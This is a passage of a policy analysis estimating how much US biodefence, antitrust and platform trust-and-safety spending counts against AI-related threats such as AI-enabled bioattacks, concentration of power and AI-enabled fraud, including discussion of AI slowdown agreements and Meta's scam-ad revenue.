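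The share of the total that went to programmes solely for biodefence also varied for reasons that had little to do with protection. It fell from 34 percent in 2009 to 8 percent in 2010 because Congress funded BioShield in large instalments meant to last several years. The BioShield money was not all spent in the year it appeared in the budget. Sell and Watson also warned that agencies had merged some biodefence programmes into larger budget lines, which made spending look higher than it was.

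The group later widened its subject to health security, which includes natural epidemics as well as chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers. For 2017, Watson and Watson estimated a total of $12.9 billion:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| General preparedness, prevention and countermeasures for several threats | over 50% |
| Radiological and nuclear threats | about 20% |
| Bioterrorism | about 13% |
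| Pandemic flu and emerging diseases | 10% |
| Chemical threats | about 3% |

The 13 percent for bioterrorism is about $1.7 billion, twice the strict figure for 2014. Most of that difference probably comes from the new categories, since health-security funding had reportedly fallen over the previous decade. *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson, 2018) continued the series. The Heritage Foundation (2020) cited a total of about $13.6 billion for 2020, based on credible outside data, and complained that the government had no clear total.

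Applying the old shares to today's budgets would be risky. BioShield has grown from the $250 million requested for 2014 to $850 million in 2026, while the White House has twice tried to abolish the Hospital Preparedness Program. The method is still useful for identifying which programmes need an individual weight.

### Philanthropic money and the cuts since 2025

Private donors spend far less on biosecurity than the US government. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together committed about $68 million in 2025, less than 2 percent of that year's budget for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). The OpenAI Foundation also makes biosecurity grants.

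At their current level of giving, donors could not make up for the proposed federal cuts. The proposed cut to BARDA's advanced research alone, $290 million, is almost twice the roughly $150 million that Coefficient had committed to biosecurity in 2026 as of September. Donors can do more where the government spends little, and air cleaning and help with DNA screening are good candidates.

Congress has so far refused the deepest cuts. The White House proposed cutting NIH's 2026 budget by about 40 percent, but Congress raised it by $400 million to $47.2 billion, according to *John Edward Fogarty*, an article about the politician NIH named its international centre after. For 2027, the White House has asked for $41 billion for NIH. *John Edward Fogarty* puts that cut at roughly $5 billion, while AMCP's *Senate Health Committees Hold Hearings on the FY 2027 HHS Budget* (2026) puts it at $3.7 billion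 and also reports a proposed $484 million cut to CDC.

Appropriations do not capture every change, because the same grant total can pay for quite different research a year later if the funder has reorganised. The NIH institute that runs most of this research used to treat biodefence and pandemic preparedness as one of its three main areas. It has since reorganised around infectious disease in general and immunology, and ASPR says that this makes the NIH numbers in its July budget an overestimate. NIH has also lost many staff.

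### How much of this counts against AI-enabled attacks

The case for counting the whole budget is that most of it pays for responses, which work much the same way whatever the source of the outbreak. If AI enables more people to cause an epidemic, hospital beds, vaccine factories and sequencing laboratories become more valuable.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. The measures would work against outbreaks of any origin, but the 20 percent figure may be too optimistic for deliberate attacks, because an attacker could try to avoid places with good surveillance.

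As with cyber defence, though, more attacks do not by themselves change the relevance weight. The weight falls if AI also helps attackers get around existing countermeasures. Sceptics can point out that little of the money is meant for such attacks. The July budget has no category for engineered agents. Its $7.3 billion for listed biological agents is for known diseases, and its $15.7 billion for flu would help mainly if the pathogen were a flu virus. There is little evidence on how much the rest would help. In 2017, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* said its authors knew of no quantitative assessment of how far almost $13 billion a year in health-security spending had reduced the risk of bioterrorism or even of natural pandemics.

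These budgets are large enough that even a strict count leaves a substantial sum. The four health agencies had $6.7 billion for countermeasures in 2025. Weighting all of it at 5 percent would give $335 million of effective spending. A sceptic might count only NIH's $590 million of threat-agnostic work, at a weight of 20 percent, and get $118 million. Both figures exceed the $65 million that Coefficient gave to biosecurity that year.

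Nobody has published a figure for labelled spending on AI-enabled biological attacks, but Coefficient's $65 million can serve as a stand-in. The break-even weight is then about 1 percent for the full $6.7 billion and 11 percent for the narrower $590 million. One percent seems easy to reach if AI mostly helps people make known agents, since the stockpile was built for those. If AI mostly helps people design new agents, the $590 million is the fairer test, and 11 percent is still plausible for research on vaccines that scientists can adapt to an unfamiliar virus.

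## Competition enforcement

Competition enforcement, or antitrust, acts on the companies that build and sell AI, whereas cyber defence and biosecurity mostly protect people from attackers. It is mainly relevant to concentration of power, but it may also affect the risk of losing control of AI, because rivalry influences how fast companies develop AI and how much care they take.

Companies that plan a large merger must notify the authorities, who can demand changes or ask a court to block the merger. This can keep a dominant company from buying its rivals. In a monopoly case, an authority must prove that a company gained or kept its dominance by unfair means, such as contracts that shut out competitors. A court can then order the company to change its conduct or sell part of its business. Authorities can also examine the investments and cloud contracts that tie AI developers to large technology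 firms, because a cloud company that supplies a developer with money and computing power may have a lot of influence over it without buying it.

### What the US agencies spend

Two federal agencies share this work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also protects consumers from fraud, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division also prosecutes crimes such as price fixing.

Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $383.6 million for fiscal 2026. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $426.7 million for 2027, about half of it for competition. The request is $43 million more than Congress provided for 2026, but the document's tables show an increase of only $1 million because they use the 2025 budget as the baseline. The DOJ Antitrust Division received $245 million for 2026, and its *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance* requests almost exactly the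 same amount for 2027.

| Competition work | 2027 request |
|---|---|
| FTC, merger enforcement | $61.1M |
| FTC, other enforcement | $47.4M |
| FTC, other direct work | $15.0M |
| FTC, share of support costs | $89.5M |
| Antitrust Division, civil cases | $146.9M |
| Antitrust Division, criminal cases | $97.9M |
| Total | $457.8M |

The total is less than 4 percent of what civilian agencies requested for cyber security. The criminal cases concern markets such as road paving and used cars, so excluding them leaves about $360 million for the civil work that could affect AI companies.

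Merging companies pay for much of this enforcement through filing fees. Each agency expects to collect $286.3 million in fees in 2027, enough for the Division to need no tax money. The Division has also asked Congress for access to about $102 million in surplus fees, and a House subcommittee has proposed raising its budget to $313 million, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The agencies have fewer staff than these figures suggest. Steptoe cites estimates that the Division has lost at least 86 attorneys and economists since the start of President Trump's second term, and the FTC about 60. The Division has posts for only 434 attorneys. Merger reviews have legal deadlines, so a short-staffed agency is likely to cut monopoly investigations first.

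State governments, whose spending is not in the table, have instead increased their antitrust resources, and some have doubled or tripled them in three years. In 2026, 34 states won a jury verdict against the concert company Live Nation after the Antitrust Division settled its case mid-trial.

### The cases that involve AI

Neither agency publishes a budget for AI, but their cases give some idea of how much of the work concerns it.

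| Matter | What it sought | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| FTC study of AI partnerships | Information about cloud companies' deals with AI developers | Staff report, January 2025 |
| US v. Google (search) | An end to Google's search monopoly | Remedies, September 2025; both sides appealed |
| Synopsys and Ansys merger | Sale of overlapping chip-design tools | Final FTC order, October 2025 |
| European Commission and Meta | Access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants | Formal objections, February 2026 |
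| Buist v. Anthropic | Damages and a ban on an alleged slowdown pact | Complaint, September 2026 |

The FTC study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Staff found that the cloud companies had gained rights over the developers, including shares of revenue and some say in decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. Staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The study did not require any company to change its contracts.

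The Google case went much further. The court banned Google from exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share certain search data with rivals, according to the DOJ Antitrust Division's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. The ban also covers Google's AI assistant, Gemini, so Google cannot pay a phone maker to carry it exclusively. AI companies can qualify for the search data. But the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The government had already dropped its demand that Google give up its stakes in AI companies, a step that would have done more to loosen the ties between AI developers and large technology firms.

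In Europe, the dispute is about access to users. Meta changed WhatsApp's rules to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI assistants while keeping its own. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. Two months later, it told Meta it intended to order the company to readmit rivals during the investigation.

The number of cases gives a rough estimate of AI's share. The FTC took 14 antitrust actions in fiscal 2025, and only the one on Synopsys and Ansys, which make software for designing chips, was close to the AI industry. One-fourteenth of the FTC's competition budget is about $15 million. The Antitrust Division described seven civil cases it was litigating, and the Google search case has the clearest effect on AI. One-seventh of the division's civil budget is $21 million. The two shares total about $36 million a year.

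That estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three. The Division also pays for merger reviews out of its civil budget, so one-seventh is too high for an average case. But the search case was much larger than average, with a ten-week trial and a second long hearing on remedies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency's monopoly case against Amazon is its most expensive, so assuming that every case costs the same gives a poor estimate. A wider estimate of about $125 million would add the Division's cases on Google's advertising business and Apple's smartphones, as well as everything the FTC spends directly on enforcement outside mergers.

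Nobody has published a figure for labelled spending against concentration of power. If it were only $10 million a year, the break-even weight would be 28 percent for the $36 million and 8 percent for the $125 million. In biosecurity, the break-even weight for the full countermeasures budget was 1 percent. Antitrust spending, which has a different purpose, would therefore have to be unusually well targeted at concentration of power to add substantially to the spending against it.

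### Market power and political control

Antitrust law deals with market power, a company's ability to charge more, offer less or shut out competitors. The concentration-of-power threat concerns control over a society. Either can exist without the other. Google's search monopoly earned it a great deal of money without giving it control of courts or elections. Four AI companies could compete fiercely for customers while the head of one, or a government that buys from all four, used AI to seize political control without any prior change in market share.

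US antitrust law allows a company to become dominant by making a better product. The FTC would have no case against a developer just because its models were far ahead of everyone else's, even though that might be the most dangerous situation.

Competition still helps indirectly, because a market with several AI suppliers has more people who could refuse to help a would-be autocrat or raise the alarm. An autocrat who depends on a single supplier needs only that company's cooperation. The part of antitrust law closest to the problem of power held by a small group is probably its ban on the same person sitting on the boards of competing companies. In Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the FTC filed a brief on how courts should apply that ban.

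Federal antitrust enforcement is a much weaker check when the threat comes from the government itself. The head of the Antitrust Division left in February 2026, reportedly because of tensions with the White House. A few months later, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct charge of the Division without an announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. In a September speech defending the role of political appointees in enforcement, he said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360, *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*). Even if he is right about the Constitution, an enforcer that answers to the president is unlikely to restrain a president who uses AI to gain power.

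Competition enforcement could even let an administration influence how AI companies treat its supporters and critics, through the conditions it sets for approving a deal. When the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG merged in 2025, the FTC made them promise not to coordinate in steering advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The agency presents this as a defence of free speech, but an administration could use the same kind of condition to influence AI companies. State enforcers are a partial safeguard because they answer to different voters and, as the Live Nation verdict shows, can continue a case after the federal government settles.

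### Whether rivalry makes AI less safe

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a commercial "race to the bottom" can worsen the risks of losing control of AI systems and of criminals misusing them. Safety work takes time, and a developer that pauses to do it may lose customers to one that doesn't. He concluded that developers must improve their models more slowly.

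If he is right, successful antitrust enforcement could make matters worse. A developer with a long lead can more easily delay a release. Remedies that open distribution to rivals or give them data shorten that lead, and blocking a merger between two developers keeps them competing. Antitrust law generally treats faster improvement as a benefit to consumers, but someone worried about loss of control may consider it harmful.

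Critics of the large companies accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the present race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A company with a secure lead might use the extra time to work on safety or to entrench itself, and outsiders would have little power to make it choose safety.

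An alternative to weakening competition would be to require every developer by law to pass the same safety tests. A careful company would then no longer lose business by doing them, and companies could still compete in everything else. Amodei has long wanted AI companies to compete on safety. That may work for failures that customers can see, such as a model that deletes their files, but it is less likely to work for a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

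Enforcement so far seems to have had a small effect on the race between AI developers. Search data may help a rival build a better search assistant, but training a leading model takes computing power and staff that no court has ordered anyone to share. The FTC's study of partnerships did not change any contracts. Access to WhatsApp's users, which Meta's rivals want, would affect who profits from assistants more than who builds the most capable model first.

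The same dollar of enforcement spending can therefore need a modest positive weight against concentration of power and a slightly negative weight against loss of control, where it would reduce effective spending.

### Whether antitrust deters safety agreements

Companies that cannot slow down alone might agree to slow down together, but antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to that. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

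Safety does not fit easily into that comparison. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe. A pact between companies to develop AI more slowly would probably meet the same objection, while an agreement to share test methods or warn each other about dangerous behaviour would be much easier to defend.

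In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

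On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If a court accepted that reasoning, a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against asking for permission.

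The agencies' record gives companies further reason for caution. In 2025, the FTC had the four largest makers of heavy trucks declare a clean-engine agreement with California's air regulator unenforceable. The truck makers also promised not to sign another deal with a state that would let competitors enforce it against each other. The FTC and the Antitrust Division filed a brief in a case where Texas and other states accuse large investors of pressing coal companies to produce less. Both matters involve alleged limits on output that supporters could defend on environmental grounds, and an AI slowdown would also limit output for a public purpose.

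Opponents of an exemption reply that companies often use safety as an excuse to protect themselves from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse, though it also proposes a structure for safety talks. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or building barriers against newcomers. Congress has not helped the companies much either. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt earlier in the year to include a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

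An agreement among AI companies to slow development could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it could also concentrate power in the people who control it. The current leaders are the companies best placed to agree on a limit on the pace of development, and a limit that also applied to smaller developers would protect the leaders' position. Regular private meetings about pace would also give a few executives a say over a technology that affects everyone.

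Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a new exemption from Congress but thought guidance from the agencies would help. A company can already ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter, which says whether the Division intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One respondent objected that agencies have no expertise in weighing safety against competition, and that doing so once would open antitrust to every other social goal. That is a good argument against letting agencies approve a slowdown, but a much weaker one against a letter that permits companies to share the results of safety tests.

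Current law may allow more collective safety work than the companies suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several legal routes are already available, with different degrees of protection. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Division reports that the government has expanded its use of the Act for defence supplies and critical minerals. An AI agreement would need the administration's support, though, and Trump has rejected the industry's calls for regulation.

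Companies can also act alone without antitrust permission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. But a company that slows down while its rivals do not will soon fall behind, so unilateral steps are a poor substitute for a common rule.

Most of this deterrence comes from the law itself and from private lawsuits, which would continue if Congress abolished both agencies' budgets. It is therefore a weak reason to give their spending a large negative weight. Extra money could even reduce the harm if it paid for clear guidance. The FTC's competition budget is about $355,000 per full-time post, so five people working on guidance for a year would cost about $1.8 million. The bigger difficulty is political, because the guidance would make cooperation easier for companies whose motives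 the agencies' leaders distrust.

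## Trust and safety teams at online platforms

Trust and safety teams write and enforce the rules on what people may post, sell and advertise online. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reports spending about $5 billion a year on safety and security, more than ten times what the two US antitrust agencies requested for competition work in 2027. Among AI threats, these teams mostly deal with fraud and manipulation, because scammers and propagandists usually need a platform to reach people.

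Software scans posts, and human reviewers take many doubtful cases. Meta calls its approach "remove, reduce, inform". It deletes posts that break its rules, shows other problematic posts to fewer people, and adds context to help users judge what they see. Investigators look for operations that use networks of fake accounts to try to sway public opinion. Meta had removed 150 of these operations by September 2021, according to its *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021). Child-protection staff close accounts belonging to children under 13 and report sexual exploitation to a US clearinghouse. Fraud teams try to keep scammers from posting and advertising.

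AI has given all of these teams more to do. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, identified 63 scam advertisers that spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025). The scammers used deepfake videos of politicians such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders to promote government benefits that did not exist. Meta removed over 344,000 ads in three months for apps that turn photographs of real people into fake nudes, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Blackmail with such images is a form of AI-enabled fraud, but much of the harm the images cause falls outside all five threat models.

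Ordinary enforcement should work fairly well against generated content. A scammer with a deepfake still needs an account, a way to pay for ads and somewhere to collect the victim's money, and a propagandist still needs many accounts that act together. These clues are the same whether a person or AI made the content. But AI increases the volume. Winters (2026) told a Senate committee that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI went on sale. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because untraceable cryptocurrency payments and organised crime have also made fraud easier.

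### Misuse teams at AI companies

AI developers have similar teams. At OpenAI and Anthropic, software checks customers' requests for signs of misuse, and investigators close the accounts of people who use the models for scams, fake accounts or hacking. These teams can stop a scam before anyone sees it. They also look for attempts to develop biological weapons, which a social network would rarely notice. But the teams cannot see what people do with models they download and run themselves.

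Most tallies of AI safety spending would miss these teams. Manifund's list covers grants, and the older estimate based on company headcounts covered research on advanced AI. Anthropic's 6 percent figure for safety covers computing for research and development, so it probably excludes most of the cost of checking customers' requests. The salary of an investigator who hunts fake accounts would therefore count towards the $5 billion at Meta, but at OpenAI it would not count towards any published total, even if OpenAI called the job AI safety.

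### What the platforms say they spend

TikTok says it spends $2 billion a year on trust and safety. Meta has given several figures since 2021, and the latest is hard to reconcile with the others.

| Date | What Meta declared | Total since 2016 implied by the earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Over $13B since 2016 | – |
| November 2021 | Over $5B for 2021 | about $14B at the end of 2021 |
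| April 2024 | About $5B in 2021, $6B in 2022 and $5B in 2023; over $20B since 2016 | about $25B at the end of 2023 |
| October 2024 | Over $50B since 2016 | about $30B, if Meta kept spending $5B a year |

The November 2021 figure comes from *Helping People Have Safe Experiences Is Best for Our Business* (Bickert, 2021), and the April 2024 figures come from Meta's written answers to the US Senate (Meta, 2024). To reach $50 billion on the same definition, Meta would have had to spend about $25 billion in the first ten months of 2024. It would also have had to average nearly $6 billion a year since 2016, more than it spent in 2021 or 2023, even though it began that period with a quarter of the staff.

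Currency could explain part of the gap. Meta's head of public policy for Canada gave Canadian MPs the $50 billion figure without saying whether it was in US or Canadian dollars (openparliament.ca, 2024). At the exchange rate at the time, 50 billion Canadian dollars was about US$36 billion, which is still about US$6 billion too high.

A wider definition that includes privacy could explain the rest. Meta reports its privacy spending separately, and had spent more than $8 billion on it since 2019, according to *Reflecting on Meta's $8 Billion Investment in Privacy* (Protti, 2025). Adding that to the $30 billion gives US$38 billion, or about 52 billion Canadian dollars, which fits "more than $50 billion". The match may be a coincidence, and the figure could also be a slip of the tongue. Meta does not appear to have published a newer total, so the best figure available is its $5 billion for 2023,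 which was just under 4 percent of its revenue.

Meta says about 40,000 people work on safety and security. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) reports that this number includes outside contractors. When senators asked how much of the budget went to fighting child exploitation, Meta said it does not divide its spending that way, because the same tools and teams often deal with several harms. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Meta spends on fighting fraud, and even Meta might struggle to work out how much it spends on fighting fraud that uses AI.

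### Meta's income from scam ads

Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents obtained by the news agency Reuters. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the agency's prize-winning articles. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion that year, or 10.1 percent of its revenue. That is roughly three times what it spends on safety and security. The estimate includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. Ads with clear signs of fraud bring in about $7 billion a year, according to another document.

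Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1 percent "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it counted many legitimate ads and that the company later found the true share to be lower, but he would not give the new number. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months. In the documents, Meta aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027, which would leave most of this income in place.

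In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vets suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million. Legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake counted toward the limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, argued that a company willing to forgo only $135 million to tackle a $16 billion problem would leave the problem largely intact. The $135 million covers six months and the $16 billion a full year, but the limit is still less than 2 percent of half the $16 billion.

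A safety budget covers salaries and software, but not the income a company gives up when its staff remove a paying advertiser, which can be the larger cost. In 2024, Meta calculated that 19 percent of its $18 billion in advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Over a full year, that reduction would have cost Meta about $1.8 billion if nobody else had bought the advertising space, nearly seven times what the 0.15 percent limit would allow.

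According to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause after "follow-up from Zuck", a reference to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 banned ads again made up about 16 percent of its revenue from China. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Either way, Meta stopped work that had halved the problem, though its total safety budget may hardly have changed.

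Some of Meta's measures against fraud also bring in money. The company bans an advertiser only when its software estimates at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. It charges other likely scammers more for their ads to discourage them. Stone said tests of this policy found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, so the policy probably does some good. But it also gives Meta a reason to keep a suspicious advertiser, since, as Uren pointed out, Meta profits from the penalty.

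Meta's AI can make a scam more persuasive. When Horwitz bought test ads that promised investors 10 percent a week, Meta's advertising software offered ten new versions, some showing AI-generated people. One suggested text promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz rejected the suggestions, but a real scammer would have had better ads within minutes. Spending on tools like this is outside the safety budget and may deserve to count as negative in a total of spending against AI-enabled fraud.

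The available measures of success are weak. Meta says it removed 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025 before the first Reuters article was published. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, according to Indicator. Neither number measures how many scams remained, and a platform with more fraud has more to remove. User reports depend on whether people think reporting is worth the trouble. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scammers messaging users.

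Outside checks can mislead as well. When Japanese regulators began searching Meta's public ad library for scams, Meta's staff ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Stone said this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms, which is a benefit. But it left fewer scams in the regulators' search results than on the rest of the platform, and Meta then used the method in other countries. Studies based on the library may therefore understate how common scam ads are.

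### Fewer automatic removals

In January 2025, Meta cut back the automatic systems that looked for threats, hate and harassment, saying it wanted fewer mistakes and more free speech. It also ended its US fact-checking programme and began recommending more political posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a report on the effects in June 2026.

Its researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. They sorted the comments with two OpenAI models. The counts below come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* and Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back*. The rates are those counts divided by the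 total number of comments, which rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Most of the increase in abuse therefore came from the increase in comments. The number of threats quadrupled, but their rate rose by only about two-thirds, and the rate of bullying did not change. The number of threats matters more to a politician, but the rate is a better measure of the effect of weaker enforcement, and it suggests a much smaller effect than the headlines did.

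Even that smaller effect might have other causes. The second period began as President Trump returned to office, when political anger may have risen anyway, and CCDH had no similar platform for comparison. The sorting was about 79 percent accurate, which presumably means that about a fifth of the flagged comments were wrongly flagged. If the figure applied to all the comments, there would be about 1.6 million errors, sixteen times the number of comments classed as abusive. Wrongly flagging a fifth of the comments would not change the comparison much if the error rate was the same in both periods.

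Meta said the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). This could be true even if CCDH is right, because comments about 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

The study did not look for AI-generated comments, so it is only indirect evidence about AI threats. Its most useful figures for judging budgets come from Meta's transparency reports. In the three areas where Meta changed its policy, automatic removals fell from 35 million pieces of content in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Reports from the public rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. The policy change roughly halved this part of Meta's enforcement, but Meta's total spending might not have changed at all.

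### Fewer staff and more automation

Most large platforms laid off trust and safety staff in 2022 and 2023, according to *‘We Want You To Be A Proud Boy’*, a report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Meta laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It was also putting so much computing power into virtual reality and AI that managers told safety staff to limit their own use and just "keep the lights on". Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company has since added many staff to work on scam ads.

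In 2025, Meta planned to let AI replace people in assessing the privacy and social risks of its products, according to WBHM's *trust and safety*. It also cut more than 100 jobs in privacy and risk management. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes an internal memo that credited automated checks with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". In the same year that it automated these reviews, Meta switched off much of its automatic search for abuse. By June 2026, Ynetnews was describing a retreat from content safety across the industry, partly because AI moderation tools are expensive to run.

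Automation makes spending a poorer measure of protection. If software can check a post for a fraction of what a human reviewer costs, a platform could cut its budget and still catch more scams. It could also replace its reviewers with a cheap system that misses new kinds of fraud, and its spending would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, donors and regulators would need an independent measure of how many scams reach users.

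### Whether a large budget means enough funding

Bickert, who ran content policy at Meta, argued in 2021 that safety is in the company's commercial interest, because users dislike harmful content and advertisers don't want to appear beside it. That explains well why platforms remove hate speech and fake accounts. It works less well for fraudulent ads, because the scammer is the advertiser and the victim or the victim's bank usually bears the loss.

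Jonathan Bellack, who worked on advertising and abuse at Google for fifteen years, thinks big platforms will always underfund safety. He argues in *Rob's Notes 36* that the platforms have "effectively infinite" money and that every team asks for more of it. Executives cannot judge each request in detail, so they compare teams by a few numbers. A sales team can promise revenue, and lawyers can point to companies that fraud has ruined. Safety teams lose out because nobody has defined how safe is safe enough. Bellack notes that X, formerly Twitter, survived after Elon Musk cut its trust and safety staff by 30 to 50 percent, which suggests to other executives that they could spend less.

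Meta's documents support part of this. In 2022, the company classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, and one document blamed a lack of investment in automatic detection. But by 2024 staff had estimated how much money came from banned ads, what the main remedies would cost and how well they worked, which is the kind of data Bellack says safety teams lack. Executives still held back, so the prospect of losing revenue explains Meta's behaviour on scams better than a shortage of metrics does. Bellack's account seems to fit harassment better, because removing it costs a platform little advertising income.

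The clearest example is identity checks for all advertisers. Google began introducing them in 2020 and says it has verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers. Meta estimated that doing the same would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue, or $7.9 billion a year at the 2024 level. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70 percent of Meta's revenue already comes from advertisers it considers verified. Scammers can also use AI to forge the documents, as consultants working for Meta found in China.

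Even so, the checks would probably save society more than they cost. Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of successful US scams. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours combines this with a Federal Trade Commission estimate of $158 billion a year in US fraud losses to estimate that scams involving Meta's platforms cost Americans roughly $50 billion a year. Preventing 4 percent of those losses for one year would cover the $2 billion, and preventing 20 percent would cover the lost revenue as well. The $50 billion may be too high because, as Uren points out, some of these scams may have started elsewhere and used WhatsApp only for messages.

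Taiwan made the checks compulsory and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its profit there, and the company complied. In Meta's tests, compulsory checks immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29 percent. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96 percent, though it had also built its own scanning system and a reporting portal. Meta's software showed the blocked ads to more people in other countries, which offset some of the reduction.

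Taiwan collected only about $590,000 in fines from Meta in 2025. As with DNA screening, a legal requirement achieved a lot for very little public money. A rule that made platforms repay scam victims could have a larger effect. Meta calculated that such rules in Europe and Britain might cost it up to $9.3 billion, almost twice its yearly safety budget. A cost that large would give Meta a strong reason to remove scams it now profits from.

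Platforms fund the work that costs them least and leave other work undone, even when it would help the public more. The case for neglectedness assumes instead that funders take the best opportunities first. Meta and TikTok together declare about $7 billion a year in spending. At a relevance weight of 5 percent, that adds $350 million of effective spending against AI-enabled fraud and manipulation, over half the total Manifund lists for 2025. This sum matters to a donor considering another scam detector, because platforms already buy detectors. It should not discourage donors from campaigning for advertiser checks or liability rules, since the platforms' budgets don't pay for that work and Meta has lobbied against such rules.

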